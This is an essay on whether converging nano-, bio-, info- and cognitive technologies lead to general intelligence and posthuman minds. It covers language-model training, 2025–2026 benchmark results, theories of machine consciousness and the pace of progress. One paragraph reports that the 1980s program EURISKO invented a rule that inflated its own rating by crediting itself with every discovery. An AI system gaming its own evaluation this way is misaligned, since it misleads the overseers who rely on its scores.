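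A description of minds and machines in terms of atoms and algorithms may be true without helping anyone build a mind. A spreadsheet and a chess program are both algorithms, but knowing this does not help anyone turn one into the other. Similarly, the same physics applies to a living brain and one that has recently died, so knowing that brains are made of atoms does not show how to make one that thinks.

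In his contribution to the 2002 report, Larry Todd Wilson passed over the missing theory when he moved from understanding the brain to human-like intelligences on the internet. That step needs a theory of which features of the brain produce intelligence, and a way to build those features into software. Even a good explanation can come long before anyone can build a working copy. William Harvey explained in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, but surgeons did not put an artificial heart into a patient until 1969, and a heart is much simpler to imitate than a mind.

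More data might not produce the theory either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the usual methods of their field on the 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It ran many home computers and games machines of the 1970s and 1980s. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors, so Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every signal.

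In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran three video games on a simulated chip and disabled one transistor at a time. Some transistors were essential for Donkey Kong but not for the other games. A neuroscientist who found the same thing in a brain might suspect a Donkey Kong centre, but these transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two numbers, and only one of the games depended on them. None of the methods they tried revealed how the chip is organised. Better methods may exist, and brains may be easier to interpret in some respects. Still, the experiment counts against Robinett's assumption that enough measurement will lead to full understanding.

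Dupuy and Grinbaum recount an older argument that a theory of the expected kind might not exist. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that has a complete, unambiguous description in a finite number of words. Five years later the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether our most complex behaviour has such a description. Some abilities do, such as recognising that two figures of different sizes are both triangles. But he conjectured that the simplest description of the general ability to see that one thing resembles another might be the network that has it.

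If von Neumann was right, there is no short recipe for general intelligence, and a plan that waits for cognitive scientists to write one would fail. That does not rule out building a generally intelligent network by other means, and von Neumann expected the builders of complex machines to end up as baffled by them as people are by complex things in nature. Dupuy and Grinbaum worried that engineers would deliberately start processes they could not control, and would count it a success when the results surprised them. They did not conclude that convergence would fail.

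### Starting with a brain

An implant or an edited gene does not have to supply general intelligence, because the person already has it. Researchers who build polygenic scores know very little about how most of the variants in them affect thinking, but the embryo still develops a working brain.

This answers the objection that enhancement lacks the right organisation, but the answer, like Vinge's case for starting with people, weakens as the changes get larger. A brain with one greatly enlarged ability may be unable to use it well, as Shereshevsky's memory suggests.

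Emulation also takes its organisation from a brain, but moves it to a machine. Drexler saw the appeal of this in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he conceded that programming genuine artificial intelligence would "require new science", which put it "beyond firm projection". He also thought that nobody could take in a whole brain at once, because if everyone on Earth, then about five billion people, watched the activity of a single brain, each person would have to follow tens of thousands of synapses. This is a good reason to look for a method that does not depend on understanding the whole brain, but a poor argument that brains are beyond understanding, since engineers understand chips with billions of transistors by grouping them into larger units.

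Drexler proposed copying the brain without first understanding how it works as a whole, much as a compiler translates programs into a form the computer can run, regardless of what they are for. He wrote that molecular machines the size of viruses could examine a brain one cell at a time. Engineers would learn how neurons work, design faster artificial ones, and connect them in the same pattern. He reasoned that if the parts and the way they fit together were all right, the whole would be right too.

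The simulated 6502 shows that people could copy a working processor without understanding it. The simulation plays Donkey Kong because its makers copied the chip's transistors and connections, which they could have done without knowing what any group of transistors was for. Its success is therefore compatible with Jonas and Kording's failure to explain the chip.

The chip was an unusually easy case, however, because its transistors are switches whose behaviour engineers already knew. A compiler likewise works only because its author knows exactly what every instruction does in both languages. Copying a brain would take an equally accurate theory of its parts, so "if they make all the parts right" is a demanding condition. The unfinished emulations of a worm suggest that such a theory is hard to get. Drexler's argument still answers the objection, because the missing organisation is in the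 original brain, and nanotechnology and biotechnology might supply the instruments needed to copy it.

Kurzweil made a similar proposal in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. He wanted to probe the brain's circuits and "copy a proven design" that had taken several billion years to develop. He also hoped that scans would provide templates for designing intelligent machines. Redesign, unlike copying, requires a theory of how the brain works, and the experience with the 6502 suggests that a finished scan will not automatically provide one.

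### Letting a machine find its own organisation

Writing for Edge, Moravec preferred following the path of evolution to programming or copying intelligence, because evolution had at least worked once. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, neither conscious reasoning nor simulated neurons had ever produced human-scale intelligence, and nobody could tell how hard either approach would be. He estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years for half a billion years. Machines were growing more complex ten million times as fast, which would mean doubling about every 18 months.

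Size is a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, nearly six times as much as a person's. Evolution added brain tissue but also kept the arrangements that worked, and a machine developed the same way would need a means of selecting them.

Drexler described an early attempt called EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat and others developed at Stanford. It used rules of thumb to suggest ideas, judge the results and propose new rules. In 1981 Lenat gave it the 200 pages of rules for a naval war game that he had never played. The program designed fleets each night and tested them against one another in simulated battles, and Lenat weeded out the bad ones the next morning. The resulting fleet won the national tournament, although the other players had laughed at it. EURISKO won again the next year under changed rules.

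Lenat gave EURISKO about 40% of the credit. Without supervision, the program could go badly wrong. One rule it invented reached the highest possible rating by crediting itself with helping to discover every valuable idea. Lenat had to add more rules to prevent this, so much of the system's organisation still came from him.

Today's language models get much less of theirs from a programmer. A model starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which have random values. Training then repeats the following steps:

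1. The network reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word.
2. The training program measures the error as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to what actually came next. A probability of one in eight gives an error of 3 bits, and one in two gives an error of 1 bit.
3. The program works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

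Each training step changes every weight *w* to *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many steps, developers usually train the model further by rewarding it for solving problems and completing tasks. They choose the design of the network, the texts and the rewards, but they do not specify how it should translate Finnish or find the fault in an argument, and afterwards they can explain only some of how it does so. This fits von Neumann's conjecture well, because nobody has a complete description of what such a model can do that is shorter than the model itself.

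Lanier was therefore right that faster chips would not be enough, but wrong about where the rest would come from. He had seen no evidence that Moore's law could overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Researchers have since made some, including the transformer, a 2017 network design that lets a model use any earlier part of a text when it predicts the next word. But the program that trains a language model is short, and the same program can produce a translator or a chemistry tutor, depending on the training data.

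Language models also owe part of their organisation to human brains, because they learned from an enormous amount of text by people who already had general intelligence. Emulation draws on human brains too, but through a scan rather than through writing.

### How general AI had become by late 2026

No single test measures all of general intelligence. *Humanity's Last Exam*, published by Long Phan and colleagues in January 2025, tests breadth with about 2,500 expert questions in more than a hundred subjects. The best model at the time answered 8% of them correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had answered 74.2% correctly using tools.

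The rise is a little less dramatic than it looks, because Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so early scores were bound to be low. The score of 74.2% is still remarkable, since no human knows enough about enough subjects to get near it. But each question has a definite answer that a marker can check, and Phan and colleagues warned that a high score would not be enough to show general intelligence.

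The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The median project had taken a human professional about 11 hours. Judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In its November announcement, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

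Controlling a body is further from what a language model learns by predicting text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, also from November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

Together, these results are strong evidence of broad ability. The developers achieved them by training software on conventional chips, without nanobots, brain scans or altered human brains. Anyone who argued in 2002 that software would stay narrow until the other fields contributed was wrong.

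Performance is still uneven. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on almost three in five of the freelance projects, though human freelancers had completed all of them. The percentages from the three tests are not directly comparable, but the pattern makes sense, because an exam question arrives complete and needs one short answer, while a freelance project may require many files that agree with one another, hours of work without a serious mistake, and a sense of what the client would like. Critics had used a similar distinction, between simple and complicated connections to the surroundings, to explain why software lagged behind hardware.

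This unevenness does not look like a fixed limit, since the score on freelance work rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Other weaknesses are harder to judge from these tests. A simulated robot does not wear out or break real dishes, so success in simulation may not carry over fully to a real kitchen. All three tests also measure what a system can do with a task it has just received. A system could do well on them without being good at learning a job over months, as a new employee does through mistakes and conversations with colleagues.

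### The kinds of convergence that survive

The objection refutes any argument that memory, speed and molecular precision add up to intelligence, as well as the inference from shared building blocks. It is weaker against plans that specify where the organisation would come from.

| Form of convergence | Source of the organisation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Denser memory and faster chips become intelligent by themselves | None | The objection defeats it |
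| Scientists measure the brain, understand it and design a mind | A theory that nobody yet has | It remains a hope |
| Engineers copy a particular brain | The original brain | It survives if the copy is accurate enough |
| Implants or genes improve a living person | The person's own brain | It survives, but may not go beyond the human range |
| Software learns on better hardware | Training, largely on human work | It survives, but has not needed nanobots or altered brains |

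The success of learning systems refutes the critics who thought nobody could obtain general ability without first working out how to specify it. It also removes the best reason advocates of convergence had for thinking that software needed the other technologies, because the systems' organisation came from training, not molecular tools. Convergence is therefore no longer a necessary route to general intelligence, though it may still be a way to increase the intelligence of existing people.

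Copying and learning can also work together, and the fields then combine to supply organisation. In Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system, microscopes and tracing software provided the wiring map, and training found values missing from it. A model of a human brain might likewise use training to fill gaps in a scan. But the fly model only had to reproduce how a typical fly detects motion, and training a copy of a human brain to behave sensibly would not by itself restore a particular person's memories.

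## Whether a digital computer could have a mind

Software running on ordinary chips has gained broad abilities, but these do not show whether it experiences anything. If no digital computer can be conscious, AI alone might give people enormously powerful tools without producing a posthuman mind. An emulation of a person might behave like the original without experiencing anything. Robinett's plan stops needing biotechnology once a mind has left its body, but in this case biotechnology would be indispensable throughout.

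Bostrom's definition requires only one greatly enlarged capacity, so it might still count an unconscious program as posthuman. But people who hope to become posthuman presumably want to experience the result.

### The binding problem

When a yellow taxi drives past and sounds its horn, some groups of neurons in a bystander's brain respond to its edges, others to its colour and others to its movement. Neurons in another part of the brain respond to the horn. Nobody has found a single place where all this activity comes together, yet the bystander experiences one noisy yellow taxi. The binding problem is to explain how this happens.

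A program in a self-driving car can also combine a taxi's colour, position and speed in one record, and use the record to decide when to brake. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, is concerned with something else, the joining of sights and sounds into a single experience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human experience is unified, at least from moment to moment.
2. Separate parts that merely exchange signals do not add up to one experience, even if each part has a flicker of experience of its own.
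3. A classical computer, meaning one that does not compute with quantum effects, consists of such parts whatever program it runs.
4. A classical computer therefore has no unified mind.
5. "Full-spectrum" superintelligence requires knowing experience from the inside as well as mastering logic and science.
6. It will therefore be biological, or partly so. Pearce expects people who have edited their own genes to use AI as an assistant.

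Pearce supports the second claim by arguing that if 1.3 billion people in China held hands, they would not become one giant person with experiences of its own. But neurons are separate cells that exchange signals, so the same reasoning seems to rule out human minds. Pearce accepts this and concludes that neurons must do something that classical physics leaves out.

In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce therefore revises two common assumptions. The first is that matter has no experience in itself. Physics describes how an electron behaves but not what it is, and Pearce, following the philosopher Galen Strawson, suggests that experience is what the equations describe. The second is that neurons work classically. Pearce conjectures that the neurons responding to the taxi's edges, colour and movement briefly form a coherent quantum state, a whole that no list of their separate states fully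 describes.

The physicist Max Tegmark argued that quantum coherence in a warm, wet brain disappears far too quickly to play any part in thinking. Pearce accepts that coherence lasts only about 10^-15 seconds and supposes that experience is a rapid succession of coherent states, like the frames of a film. A nerve impulse lasts about a trillion times as long as one of these states, so it is hard to see how a single state could affect what a neuron does.

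Tegmark also denied that wholeness requires quantum physics, in a passage reproduced by BLTC Research, a website carrying Pearce's work. The vibration of a guitar string, for instance, belongs to the whole string and not to any one point on it. Pearce could reply that a vibration is only our summary of many moving atoms, whereas an experience exists whether or not anybody summarises it. That is a fair reply, but quantum wholeness does not obviously produce a mind either. Superfluid helium, which Pearce mentions, has a large-scale coherent quantum state, and there is no reason to think that it sees anything.

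Pearce admits that his proposal is "little more than philosophical hand-waving" until someone can test it, which would require a more sensitive instrument than any that exists. He predicts that such an instrument would find brief quantum states in the brain whose structure matched what the person was experiencing, where most scientists would expect noise.

Even if he is right, his argument does not rule out all machine minds. He allows that non-biological quantum computers might have unified minds centuries or millennia from now, so his claim that superintelligence will be biological is partly a forecast about which technology will be ready first.

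### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think that a mental state depends on what its parts do and how they affect one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that pain in a person and pain in an octopus might have very different physical bases. Substrate independence extends this idea to silicon. A keynote abstract from ESPP (2026), a philosophy and psychology conference, calls computational functionalism the dominant position in debates about AI consciousness.

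In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) gave one of the best-known arguments that a digital computer could have a mind. He described a system's functional organisation in terms of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside signals. He claimed that any two systems whose organisation is the same at a fine enough level of detail have the same experiences.

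His thought experiment begins with a man at a noisy basketball game. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every electrical and chemical signal just as the neuron did. They replace a second neuron, then a third, until only chips remain. The man behaves the same throughout. If the final system has no experience, there are two possibilities:

- Experience vanished all at once. A single neuron out of 86 billion then made the difference between a vivid basketball game and nothing, which would be a sharper break than any known law of nature contains.
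- Experience faded. At the halfway point the man saw the bright red and yellow uniforms as pale pink and murky brown, yet he sincerely insisted that they were vivid. He was rational, attentive and completely wrong about his own experience.

Chalmers thought it far more plausible that the experience never changed. He also imagined a switch between part of a brain and a silicon copy of it. If silicon produced a different experience, flipping the switch back and forth might make a red apple look blue and then red again, and the person would notice nothing.

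The chip in this story would be a product of converging technologies, since it would have to fit molecular sensors, a supply of chemical transmitters and a computer into the space of one cell. The smallest programmable robot so far has roughly 200 times the volume that Martins and colleagues give for a typical neuron. Chalmers replied that practical difficulties do not affect the principle, which is true if the difficulties are only practical.

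In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that what neurons do severely limits what could replace them. Nitric oxide, for example, diffuses through cell membranes and acts on the machinery inside. Neurons also respond to blood flow and to the surrounding glia, and they keep rebuilding themselves. Perhaps only another living neuron could do all of this. Chalmers's principle could then be true but not apply to silicon, because no silicon system would have the right organisation.

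A stronger objection applies even if the surgeons' chips work perfectly. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, points out that the procedure guarantees the same reports whether or not experience continues, so the man's assurances are no evidence that it does. Chalmers relies on the principle that a rational person with no malfunction cannot be so wrong about his own experience. But the evidence for that principle comes from ordinary brains, in which experience and function change together, as when somebody gets drowsy. The experiment holds function fixed to test whether experience could change anyway, so anyone who assumes that it could not is assuming most of the conclusion.

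The objection leaves silicon minds possible, but anyone who uses it must accept that people could be badly mistaken about what they are experiencing. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to resist the argument without accepting this. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less clear that the system is still a brain, just as no exact number of lost hairs makes a man bald. Halfway through, there might be no fact about whether the person is conscious. Their experience would then not have faded, nor would any single chip have ended it.

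Many philosophers, including Chalmers, reject the idea of borderline consciousness. Mogensen thinks the weakest part of the reply is its reliance on a brain-wide pattern, because some theories locate experience in much smaller circuits.

### Searle on simulated rain

John Searle imagined a more frightening result of gradual replacement, in which the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly telling the doctors that he sees a red object. Chalmers answered that no part of the brain could hold this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, and the chips are doing the same work as the neurons they replaced.

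In Searle's main argument, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and his written replies convince people outside that he understands the language. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, and later applied the argument to consciousness. Schwitzgebel warns against trusting intuitions about the room. Few people have reliable intuitions about a process as large as a modern language model's, which may involve hundreds of trillions of instructions for a complex exchange. A person carrying out even 100 trillion, at one a second, would need about 40,000 lifetimes of 80 years.

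Searle also argued that simulating a process does not reproduce its causal powers. In his view, brains cause consciousness through their biology, and a program that models a brain does not produce consciousness, just as a computer model of a rainstorm does not produce rain.

However, some simulations reproduce what they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, and a program that models a chess player can win real games. The rainstorm example therefore does not show whether consciousness resembles rain or arithmetic. Searle limited his argument to digital computers running programs, so on his view a machine that reproduced the brain's causal powers could be conscious.

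Other philosophers and scientists have tried to identify the biological ingredient. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, treats intelligence and consciousness as separate questions. He and the philosopher Evan Thompson have connected consciousness with the way living things continually rebuild their own parts and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody has explained why only such systems could be conscious. A solar-powered robot that made its own spare parts and repaired its shell might also count as such a system, at least in a basic way.

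### Why the hardware might matter

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more precise reason to doubt that ordinary computers are conscious. It identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. The theory's measure of this power is Φ (phi).

Two lamps illustrate a simplified version of Φ. Suppose that every second each lamp copies the other's previous state, on or off. Knowing the current state of both lamps is enough to predict the next state of both, which amounts to 2 bits of information. If the connection is cut and replaced with random signals, a lamp's current state no longer helps predict its next one. The lamps together therefore provide 2 bits more predictive information than they do separately. If each lamp had kept its own state instead, cutting the connection would have made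 no difference, and the value would be zero. For a larger system, Φ depends on the cut that makes the least difference.

A system in which signals travel only one way has a Φ of zero, because its later parts never affect the earlier ones. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example by Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, in which a network with feedback and a larger one-way network do the same job. Only the network with feedback has any integrated information, so on this theory behaviour cannot show which of the two is conscious.

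*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes from the theory that a conventional computer would probably divide into many small causal units, whatever software it ran. Even a perfect emulation of a brain on such a computer would then have no mind. But a silicon brain whose physical connections resembled those of a natural one could be conscious. If the theory is right, uploading a mind would require a new type of hardware as well as a good scan.

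Tononi's theory thus differs from functionalism on which causes count. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests a functionalist version that would measure integration in the abstract machine that a program creates, rather than in the chips that run it. Under that version, an emulation might be conscious on ordinary hardware. Both versions could give the same result for a human brain, so studying people might never show which to apply to a computer.

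### The test of 2025

The best-known rival, global neuronal workspace theory, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. Software can broadcast information too. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, and two colleagues argued that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against them. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), neutral teams showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

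| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Mainly at the back of the brain | Also in the prefrontal cortex, at the front | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked the duration; at the front, none of 655 showed the predicted pair of responses |
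| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and specialised visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither prediction |

The missing response at the front of the brain is a problem for workspace theory, because people plainly notice when a picture disappears. The lack of lasting synchrony is just as much a problem for integrated information theory, according to which connections within the network help determine what someone experiences. Another measure found brief links between the front and the visual areas, as workspace theory predicts. But that analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas needed to test integrated information theory, compared with 472 at the front.

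Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict. They tested each theory's predictions about where and when activity occurs in a human brain, because the central ideas, integration and broadcasting, are hard to test directly. A supporter of the workspace theory could therefore place the workspace in another part of the brain and keep the rest of the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data, and puts much of the blame on the measurements. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

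Even a clear winner among the theories would have left open whether a computer could have a mind. A program has no prefrontal cortex, and a theory that fits every animal brain might not apply to something built so differently. Researchers cannot settle the question by asking the program either, because developers train language models on human writing, and a model may describe feelings because people do. Schwitzgebel compares this to the viceroy butterfly, whose wings mimic those of the toxic monarch. The viceroy may be toxic too, but someone who knows it is a mimic cannot tell from its wings and would have to test it separately.

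### Outperforming people without experience

None of these arguments rules out an unconscious system that outperforms human beings. Pearce concedes that computers beat people at chess without having minds, but he tries to connect consciousness with ability in two ways.

Pearce's definition of full-spectrum intelligence includes experience, so it excludes a system that has never felt anything. Such a system would lack first-hand knowledge of pain, and Pearce is right to call that a real gap. But excluding the system by definition does not limit what it can do, and it might still design better painkillers than any human chemist by using patients' reports and measurements of their nerves.

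His other claim is that binding gives animals a practical advantage. In 2012 he observed that a bumble-bee coped with unfamiliar surroundings far better than the best robots, and he thought machines would need to solve the binding problem to catch up. Engineers can test this claim, and it already looks doubtful, since general-purpose language models can steer a simulated humanoid through most of a set of tasks.

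The theories matter more for deciding which posthumans could have experiences:

| View | AI or an emulation on ordinary chips | Hardware built like a brain | An enhanced living brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes, with the right organisation | Yes, with the right organisation | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | No unified mind | Possibly | Yes |
| Pearce's conjecture | No | Only with the right quantum states | Yes |
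| Biological views | No | Only if it shares the crucial biological features | Yes |

Enhancing a living brain is the only route compatible with all four views. Better AI performance cannot remove this advantage, but the advantage shrinks as implants take over more of the brain's work. Someone who gradually replaced their neurons with electronics, as Robinett imagined, would be undergoing Chalmers's experiment. If the critics of that experiment are right, the person could lose all experience while still reporting that nothing had changed.

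## Whether the fields speed one another up, and whether AI comes first

Even if a living brain is the surest basis for a mind, people who want to improve one may not have enough time. Developing reliable molecular tools, scanning a human brain and raising several generations of children would each take decades at the present pace, and software could far surpass human beings before any of these is done. Advocates of convergence expected the pace to increase because progress in each field would speed up the others.

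### Accelerating returns

The 2002 NBIC report called such progress "self-catalyzing". A chemical reaction catalyses itself when its product speeds up the reaction. Similarly, a better microscope might help engineers make a better chip, which could then run the software used to design the next microscope. A few years later, Bainbridge and Roco's *Progressive Convergence* described the unification of the four fields as "rapidly taking place today".

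Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) had already stated the idea as a general law. He argued that people use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. Success also attracts money and people, so the growth rate itself rises. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expected another to replace it each time.

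His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines ranged from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so the trend had continued through several changes of technology.

Kurzweil then extended the claim from computers to progress in general, whose rate he thought was doubling every decade. If the rate starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, *T* calendar years contain (10/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1) years of progress at the starting rate. A century's worth would take about 30 years, and the twenty-first century would contain nearly 15,000 years' worth. His own figures were 25 years and 20,000, because he thought the doubling time was shrinking too.

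The wider claim is hard to test because progress in general, unlike the price of a calculation, has no unit. Kurzweil came closest to a test in 2006. He estimated that the achievements of the twentieth century equalled about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and expected the same amount again by 2014 and once more in the seven years after that. By 2021, the new century should therefore have produced twice as much as the twentieth, which produced aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power, computers and the discovery of the structure of DNA. Smartphones, gene editing and deep learning are substantial achievements for two decades, but few people would say they represent twice the progress of the previous century.

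### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and founder of an institute for brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI by 2045 without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three sources they considered for that software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a copy of a brain, or a program written from scratch. They thought all three would take too long.

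Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation. In an example that also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, since a programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

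Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. His best counterargument was that the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, is far too small to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He was right about the brain's starting design. But a short set of instructions can still be hard to understand, especially when it only works inside a growing embryo, and the genome contains nothing a person has learned.

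In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) objected, much as Drexler might have, that scans let people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered that even a perfect scan does not tell modellers how the parts behave.

AI Impacts pointed out that Allen had not measured the speed of either neuroscience or AI, so his argument could not show that anything would fail to arrive by a particular date. Fifteen years later, complexity seems to have slowed brain science without slowing AI much. Allen and Greaves thought that AI research was not improving exponentially and that complexity would slow it too. They did not foresee that developers could train a broadly capable system without understanding either the brain or the finished program. Their argument weakens the case for convergence more than the case for AI alone, because Robinett's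 plan depends on understanding the brain.

### The rising price of progress

Economists have measured something like the brake in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century. To keep this up, chip companies needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If they had kept the original number of researchers, working at the later level of productivity, each doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two.

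Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the American economy, it had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s while research effort had risen 23-fold, so the growth rate fell by more than 40%.

Kurzweil's law allows for growing investment, but he expected that investment to make growth faster and faster. Bloom and colleagues found that in chips it barely kept growth steady, so each doubling cost companies more than the last. Kurzweil's curve can therefore describe the history of computing quite well without showing that progress speeds itself up.

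A process that does feed itself may still slow down. Suppose that a technology does all its own research, so that doubling its power doubles the speed of the research. Suppose also that each doubling of all the research done so far produces *r* doublings of power. Each doubling of power then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next few rows show how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take:

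| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 years |

"Self-catalyzing" progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1, and nothing about combining four fields guarantees that it will be.

Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that American firms now obtain more patents for a given amount of research, and that the link between patents and a firm's growth has stayed fairly steady, while growth from other causes has weakened. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

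The disagreement bears on whether AI will speed everything up. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of artificial researchers is what the economy needs. If Fort and colleagues are right, it would produce more ideas when ideas are not scarce. Patents are a loose measure of ideas, though, because a trivial invention counts as much as a great one. The number of transistors on a chip is a physical result, as is a working brain implant, so the evidence from chips seems a better guide to what posthumans would require.

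Progress can accelerate over centuries even as ideas get harder to find. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that people have also become better at finding ideas, and that over the long run this has generally more than made up for the difficulty.

### Did the fields merge?

Spohrer and Engelbart (2003), in *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance*, used "converging" in two senses: rapid progress in several fields at once, and growing connections between those fields. Only the connections could make the fields speed one another up, and researchers have looked for them in published papers.

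The philosopher Joachim Schummer examined co-authorship in more than 600 papers published in nanotechnology journals in 2002 and 2003. He found no unusual amount of collaboration between disciplines compared with older fields. Chemists, physicists and electrical engineers shared little more than the prefix "nano" and mostly worked separately.

Alan Porter and Jan Youtie reported in 2009 that nanotechnology papers cited work from a wide and growing range of disciplines, but that papers in much of the rest of science did too. Materials science was at the centre of their map.

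These results are compatible, because scientists can borrow a method from another field without coauthoring a paper with anyone in it. In 2007, Ismael Rafols and Martin Meyer described five research projects on molecular motors in which this happened. The researchers used instruments and references from several disciplines, although their own backgrounds were often narrower. This modestly supports convergence in the sense relevant here, where fields supply one another with tools. It is not evidence that the four fields became one, or that borrowing sped any of them up.

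In recent years AI has helped the other fields far more than brain scans and molecular machines have helped AI. AI programs trace neurons through brain scans, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Language models do depend on chips with nanoscale parts, and the idea of a neural network came from biology, but neither required the precise molecular control that Drexler wanted.

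### Forecasts and outcomes

Participants in the 2001 workshop listed benefits they expected within 10 to 20 years, or by about 2022. Wearable sensors would monitor people's health, anyone could get information instantly from anywhere, and language would be less of a barrier. These predictions have largely come true, mostly through phones and software. The participants also expected that fast connections between brains and machines would transform factory work and let people control cars, and that human bodies would become more durable and resistant to ageing. Nothing like this has happened outside a few medical trials.

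Other writers gave more exact dates:

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: the full effects of the genetic revolution | 2020 | Missed; the first CRISPR medicine won approval in 2023 |
| Kurzweil: full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: AI that exceeds human thinking | 2029 | Open |
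| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |

In 2006, Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to arrive a few years before powerful AI and to help produce it. Instead, AI has advanced enormously without that help, while molecular manufacturing has only got as far as placing a few carbon atoms. His prediction that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do", quoted in the critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), looked absurd to many people in 2006 but no longer does.

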